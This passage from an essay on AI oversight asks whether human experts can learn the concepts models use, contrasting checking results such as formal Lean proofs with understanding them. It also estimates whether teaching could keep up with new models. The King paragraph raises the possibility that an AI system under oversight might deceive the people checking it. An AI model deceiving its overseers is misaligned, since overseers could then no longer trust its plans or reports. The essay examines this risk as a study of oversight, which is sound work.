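The strong principle allows for these limits by assuming that people have enough time, along with memory aids and other tools. So even if it is true, overseers might understand a concept only after the model has acted on it. The weak principle has a further problem for safety, because it could hold for 99% of a model's behaviour but fail for the decision that overseers most need to understand.

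### Understanding a concept and checking a result

People can sometimes verify a result without learning the concepts behind it. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many include formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step by fixed rules. Mathematicians can therefore be confident that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

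Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. A researcher might want to prove something about every whole number greater than 2, but accidentally write "every whole number that is greater than 2 and less than 1". No such number exists, so the statement is true whatever it claims, and the computer will accept the proof. To catch this mistake, people need to understand the statement but not the proof.

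Mathematics is an unusually favourable case. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that mathematicians establish claims by proof, whereas other scientists rely on experiments. A laboratory can test whether a molecule binds to a protein without knowing how a model selected it. King also remarks that nature, unlike a rival in business or war, doesn't try to deceive the person doing the experiment, but an AI system under oversight might. Experiments also don't help if the plan they test could cause irreversible harm.

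"This plan will not hurt anyone" is also much harder to state formally than a theorem, because it depends on facts about the world that no proof can supply. Checking is also limited to the result being checked. A mathematician who knows that a theorem has been verified, but doesn't understand the idea behind the proof, can't say where else that idea might work or where it would fail. In the same way, overseers who check a model's plans one by one learn little about what it will do in a new situation. Checking can greatly reduce the number of concepts people have to learn, but they still need to understand the ones behind decisions that have no reliable test.

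### Could teaching keep pace?

If 20 experts each learned a different machine concept every week for 50 weeks a year, together they would learn 1,000 a year. Steerling-8B alone has 101,196 unlabelled concepts, though many of them are ordinary. If one in a hundred were new to people, the experts could learn all the new ones in about a year. But if a new model with another 1,000 such concepts came out every three months, the backlog would grow by 3,000 a year.

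These numbers are invented, but the real ones may not be much better. The AlphaZero study tried to teach only 13 concepts, with mixed success. In Go, human players' decisions stopped improving less than two years after the first strong free program appeared, whereas AlphaGo Zero's entire training took 40 days.

If different models shared the same concepts, people would have to learn each one only once. The word "lack" worked on both Gemma and Gemini, which is a small sign that meanings can carry over between models, but both come from Google and may have more in common than most. An expert who understands a concept can also teach it to others, and a new word would make that easier.

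Experts could also learn the most important concepts first. Researchers can remove a direction from a model's activations and see which decisions change, even if they don't know what the direction means. If removing it changes whether the model calls a plan safe, experts should learn that concept before one that affects only spelling. This method would miss a concept that matters only in situations the researchers didn't try.

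Everyone else would then depend on what a few experts had learned from a machine. One safeguard would be to teach two people separately and have both predict the concept's value in cases that neither they nor the teacher had chosen. If they agreed with each other but not with the values computed from the model's activations, they would have learned the teacher's explanation rather than the concept.
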